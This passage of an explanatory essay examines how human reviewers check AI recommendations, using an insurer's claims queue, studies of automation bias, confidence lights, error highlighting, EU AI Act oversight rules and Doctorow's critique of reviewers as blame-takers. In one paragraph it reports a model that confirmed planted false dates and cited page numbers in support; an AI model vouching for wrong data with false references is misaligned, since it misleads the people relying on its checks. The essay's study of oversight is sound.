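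Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes of a system that screens for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. A clinic that uses such a system for this narrow task doesn't need every doctor to be able to read those images. Similarly, if a colonoscopy clinic always uses its software, a small loss in doctors' unaided skill matters less than how many adenomas doctors find with it.

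But the trial could measure those rates only because somebody could establish who had the disease. Sánchez also describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals had begun using it, and staff hadn't noticed a problem in routine use, but it performed poorly when researchers tested it independently. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rank the patient with sepsis as higher-risk only about 63% of the time.

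A skill is therefore safer to give up when another check works without it and any failure of that check is obvious. Multiplication easily meets both conditions. The refund search meets them if the software stops the payment whenever the airline doesn't reply, but not if the software records a missing reply as "no refund". Deciding whether a father's earlier chest pains count as a diagnosed illness doesn't meet them, because any check of that decision needs someone who understands the policy.

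An insurer with 40 claims handlers may not need all of them to be able to settle a claim from scratch, but it needs enough people with that skill to write the software's rules, re-work the audit sample and take the claims that other handlers refer. Those people will eventually leave, so some beginners have to learn the whole job too.

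## Time, tools and authority for reviewers

Even a handler who knows the whole job needs time to open each file. If the insurer gives one handler 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, the handler has 72 seconds for each, or 63 with an hour of breaks. Volunteers in the invoice experiment took about 33 seconds to judge one agent action on the most helpful screen, so 63 seconds may be enough for a decision that small. But programmers who caught a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, and checking a draft claim takes about five minutes, so checking 400 claims would take more than 33 hours.

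### Fitting the work to the hours

One handler can check 84 claims in seven working hours, at five minutes each. The table compares the insurer's options for the rest. It assumes that 16 of the 400 recommendations are faulty, that a five-minute check catches 70% of faults and that a one-minute skim catches 20%. These figures are invented, as is the number of faults the routing rules find.

| Choice | Faults caught, out of 16 | What stays unchecked |
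|---|---|---|
| Skim all 400 | 3 | The attachments, in almost every claim |
| Review fewer: check only the 84 largest payments | 2, but expensive ones | Every small claim, including any fault that repeats across hundreds of them |
| Route by risk: check 84 claims that fit known patterns of error, containing 10 of the faults | 7 | 316 claims, with any kind of fault nobody has foreseen |
| Sample: check 84 claims at random | 2 | 316 claims, though the insurer learns roughly how many are faulty |
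| Add staff: five handlers check all 400 | 11 | The faults that handlers miss even with enough time |

Adding staff catches the most faults, but whether it saves money depends on the size of the claims. At £6 a check, reviewing all 400 costs £2,400 a day. Catching 11 faults saves about £13,000 if each would have cost £1,200, but only £1,100 if each would have cost £100.

Sampling mainly measures how common faults are, but adding a small random sample makes routing much safer. The handler could check 64 routed claims a day and 20 chosen at random from the others. If about 2% of those others were faulty, the random checks would include about 20 faulty claims in ten weeks, enough to reveal a common pattern that the routing rules had missed.

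Handlers shouldn't have to choose by feel which claims to check. In *VizCopilot* (2025), a study of a workplace chatbot, people were less likely to check an answer when their request felt simple, and that feeling was often wrong. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that the consultancy Accenture uses a formal rule to sort whole projects. Project owners answer four questions about risk, and higher-risk projects automatically get extra oversight.

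Reviewers can also use records of past errors to decide which part of a document to read first. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that software which writes up medical appointments most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms. The paper suggests that doctors concentrate on those parts when they can't review everything.

The most common errors aren't always the most harmful. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes 19 errors in AI-written summaries at a Japanese hospital. Twelve involved context, typically an old measurement presented as current, and five of those were major. Six were fabrications, such as an illness the patient didn't have, and five of those were major. A reviewer who looked only for context errors would have missed at least half of the major errors. Nineteen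 errors are too few to set a general rule, but an insurer could count the major errors of each type in its own audit.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

Software can also try to judge which individual recommendations are doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a trial of this by Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier measured how planted errors affect AI-trained physicians. In the new trial, 72 AI-trained physicians each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

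One group of doctors saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw its accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light for each case. Reviewers then scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. The group that saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial's registration explains how the light works. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings:

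- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green requires 100%, and the doctor still sees a standard safety warning.

Suppose ChatGPT is usually right 80% of the time. Ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% average 75%, which is below 80%, so the light turns red. A green light requires an average of 100%, so a single lower rating prevents it. GPT-5.1 gave both the advice and one of the three ratings, so only two ratings came from other models.

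Doctors can use the test accuracy to judge how much to doubt the model in general, and the light to decide where to direct that doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system as one possible remedy for automation bias. But general doubt can also make people reject good advice, as the Estonian students did, so the light may well have contributed more. The trial can't separate the two effects, because doctors in the second group saw both signals.

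Planted errors had lowered doctors' performance by 14 points in the earlier trial, so a gain of 7.6 points would reverse a substantial part of that drop. But the trials used different models, and at the lower end of the interval the gain would be too small for most employers to notice.

### When the light is wrong

A reviewer who sees no red light may look less carefully, so the light can lower the catch rate on the faults it misses. Let *s* be the share of faults that turn the light red, *C*ᵣ the reviewer's catch rate on those faults, and *C*ₒ the catch rate on the others. Then

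overall catch rate = *s* × *C*ᵣ + (1 − *s*) × *C*ₒ.

Suppose handlers catch 70% of faults without a light. With the light, they catch 90% of the faults it marks red but only 40% of the rest. The small breast-screening study found a similar drop for cancers the AI had missed. If the light turns red for 80% of faults, handlers catch 80% overall, which is better than without it. If it turns red for only half, they catch 65%, which is worse. At these figures, the light helps only if it detects more than 60% of faults.

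The trial may make the light look more reliable than it would be in a claims queue. The researchers inserted the errors into the advice, so the rating models wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes. In a real queue, all three models could misread a date the same way and all give confident ratings. Half the trial cases were also faulty. Faults may be rarer in ordinary work, so most red lights might be false alarms, and staff could learn to ignore them.

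A model can support a wrong verdict with what looks like evidence. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of facts that people had taken from published documents, then asked a model to check it. The model confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates. When the researchers swapped two columns and two rows, it missed all 40 affected cells and cited page numbers in support. The model is old by now, but a false page reference could still persuade a hurried handler that someone had checked the source.

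An insurer that wants to use traffic-light ratings should plant errors under every colour, including green. The share of errors planted under green that handlers catch will show whether they still check those claims.

### Highlighting errors and omissions

A coloured light applies to the whole recommendation, so the handler still has to find the fault. Researchers from MIT and Accenture tested a more specific aid, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. According to Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, 140 of Accenture's research staff took part. They had 70 hours to submit two summaries of company profiles, using as much or as little text from ChatGPT as they liked.

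One group of participants saw orange highlighting on statements that might be untrue and a blue note under the text listing things ChatGPT should have included. A second group saw both, plus purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt and known sources. A third group saw no highlighting.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
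| Extra time, first and second summary | – | No significant difference | 43% and 61% |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than those with it, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. Highlighting helped most with omissions. Marking text that was probably correct took people much longer and didn't help them find more omissions.

However, the researchers had no working tool and prepared the highlights with a mix of software and human work, so a real product might mark the wrong passages. They also left some errors unmarked, but MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report separately how often people caught those, which would show whether the highlights drew attention away from the rest of the text.

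All three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they were now more aware of the types of error to look for. The researchers took this as a sign of overconfidence. It could also mean that highlights point to errors without teaching people to find them, in which case staff would lose most of the benefit when the tool was unavailable.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models in an office, and the nearest newer evidence is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, notes that Bo and colleagues tested highlighting the words a model was unsure of. Like the other changes they tested, this brought little overall benefit, and in some conditions people became more confident after a poor decision. Some of the difference may be because the Accenture staff's highlights came partly from human checking, while those shown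 to Bo's participants came from the model's own uncertainty. *VArify* (2026) also cites a study in which even specialists trusted wrong answers too much when they came with a helpful-looking diagram. A highlight will probably help most if clicking it opens the source.

### The authority to say no

Even with enough time and a good screen, a handler can stop a payment only if the job allows it. Handlers first need access to the original record. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A participant in *VizCopilot* who said "I just don't trust a summary" wanted the software to point to the exact file.

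The handler also needs to be able to refuse about as easily as approve. The emissions experiment showed that people wrongly approve more often when objecting takes extra effort. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes an imagined system for student enquiries in which staff can approve, edit or refer each case. When dozens of cases are waiting, approving them is the quickest way through the queue. The article also raises the question of whether staff can pause the process, request more information or reverse a completed action.

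One solution is to make accepting a recommendation take as much effort as rejecting it. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* is a protocol for a study of AI-written instructions for patients leaving hospital. The doctor evaluates every document on the same form and lists any errors under seven categories, such as omissions and contradictions. Approving a document without reading it would save less effort, because the doctor would still have to fill in the form. An insurer's handlers could not fill in such a form 400 times a day, but the insurer could let them stop a payment with one click and a short reason, and have a colleague work out the correct sum.

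Managers can undo all of this with a badly chosen target. If the insurer ranks handlers by claims closed per hour, a handler who waits for the recording of a customer's call will look like the worst on the team. A limit on objections has the same effect. Managers still need some measure, because a handler who stops every payment isn't doing the job either. They could have a colleague re-work a sample of the claims each handler stopped and count how many objections were sound. A handler with many sound objections has probably found a fault in the model.

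Finally, objections must lead to changes. If the model keeps missing airline refunds, a named person must, by a set deadline, either give it the refund notices or stop assigning it those claims. The handlers should hear the result. Otherwise they will keep correcting the same fault, and may reasonably conclude that nobody reads their reasons.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both training and oversight, but only the training duty applies in December 2026. Article 4 originally required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording from 27 July to reduce the burden on smaller businesses. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's experience and how they will use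 the system. The new text states that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. An insurer could therefore comply by running a sensible course and still have handlers who miss most planted errors.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

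The 2026 regulation postponed both articles without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain safety laws. For most systems on the market by then, the duties will apply only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

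The travel insurer's claims model may never fall under Article 14, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. For machinery, the European Union has told the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI, including human oversight, to the separate machine safety rules by 2 August 2028.

British data protection law applies more directly to a claims queue. When a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, that person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. According to the ICO's draft guidance, occasional spot checks don't turn automated decisions into human ones.

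None of these rules sets a minimum time for a decision. "Necessary support" in Article 26 could reasonably include enough time to read the file, but an employer can keep a list of trained overseers and still give each of them 63 seconds per case.

### Is the reviewer there to check or to take the blame?

The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* that many employers want a reviewer mainly so that someone other than the company can be blamed.

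Doctorow's example is a 2025 summer reading guide from the publisher Hearst that recommended books a chatbot had invented. One freelance writer had produced almost all of the 64-page supplement. A journalist who once worked on similar lists recalled a team of three interns, an experienced editor and a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the freelance writer's real job was to be an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's term for someone who absorbs the blame.

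Doctorow calls such a worker a *reverse centaur*, a person who serves as a machine's assistant. He makes the same charge about hospitals. Miessler's *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* quotes him as saying that the radiologist's job is really "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes."

Doctorow's objection fits a handler with 400 claims a day, who couldn't have found most of the faults however hard they tried. It fits less well where staff have time to check recommendations and can refuse them. Doctorow used AI to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts, found the quotation he wanted and then listened to the original audio to confirm it. He was also reviewing AI output, but he chose the tool, set his own pace and had the recording to check against. His objection is therefore mostly to employers who control the workload and leave the worker responsible for the faults.

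Jeremy Grifski, a lecturer in engineering, doubts that review can work even under better conditions. In The Renegade Coder's *Human Review of AI Output Is Not the Path Forward*, he argues that reviewing erodes the skills it depends on and that models produce work faster than anyone can read it. He admits he skims other people's code and relies on tests, because he trusts the person who wrote it. He thinks each invented citation caught in court suggests others got through. That is plausible, but caught errors alone can't show how many errors reviewers missed.

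If people check badly, a company could replace them with automated tests, which have clear advantages where a fixed rule can settle the question. Software can compare the payee's account with the claim form 400 times a day without fatigue, and when it fails, an engineer can correct the rule for every later claim. There is also a strong case for automated tests where human review is very weak, as with the dangerous command that few of Anthropic's testers refused.

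Grifski rejects using another model as the judge, and tests on scientific papers give him some support. *ProReviewer* (2026) used a model to look for one deliberate error in each of 115 papers. It found 27% of the errors, the best result among the systems compared. Some of the errors it missed appeared in its working notes but not in the final review. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) likewise found that automated reviewers struggled to spot planted contradictions, even though some of the altered passages read unnaturally. The model used in *ProReviewer* was small, so today's leading models may do considerably better. Neither result shows that people would have caught more.

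The best argument for keeping a responsible person holds even if that person catches no more errors than software. Some claims depend on questions that nobody wrote a test for, such as what the insurer told a customer on the phone. And a customer whose claim the insurer has wrongly refused needs somebody who can find out what happened and pay her. Learning that a human was involved somewhere is little comfort, as the University of Kent article points out.

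A reviewer doesn't have to approve every payment a language model recommends. An insurer could use fixed tests for routine checks, send doubtful claims to handlers with enough time to read them, and make a named manager responsible for the whole arrangement, including the size of the queue. When a wrong payment gets through, the manager can give the same claim to three other experienced handlers, mixed in with other claims and under the same time limit. If they approve it too, blaming the first handler won't prevent another wrong payment.
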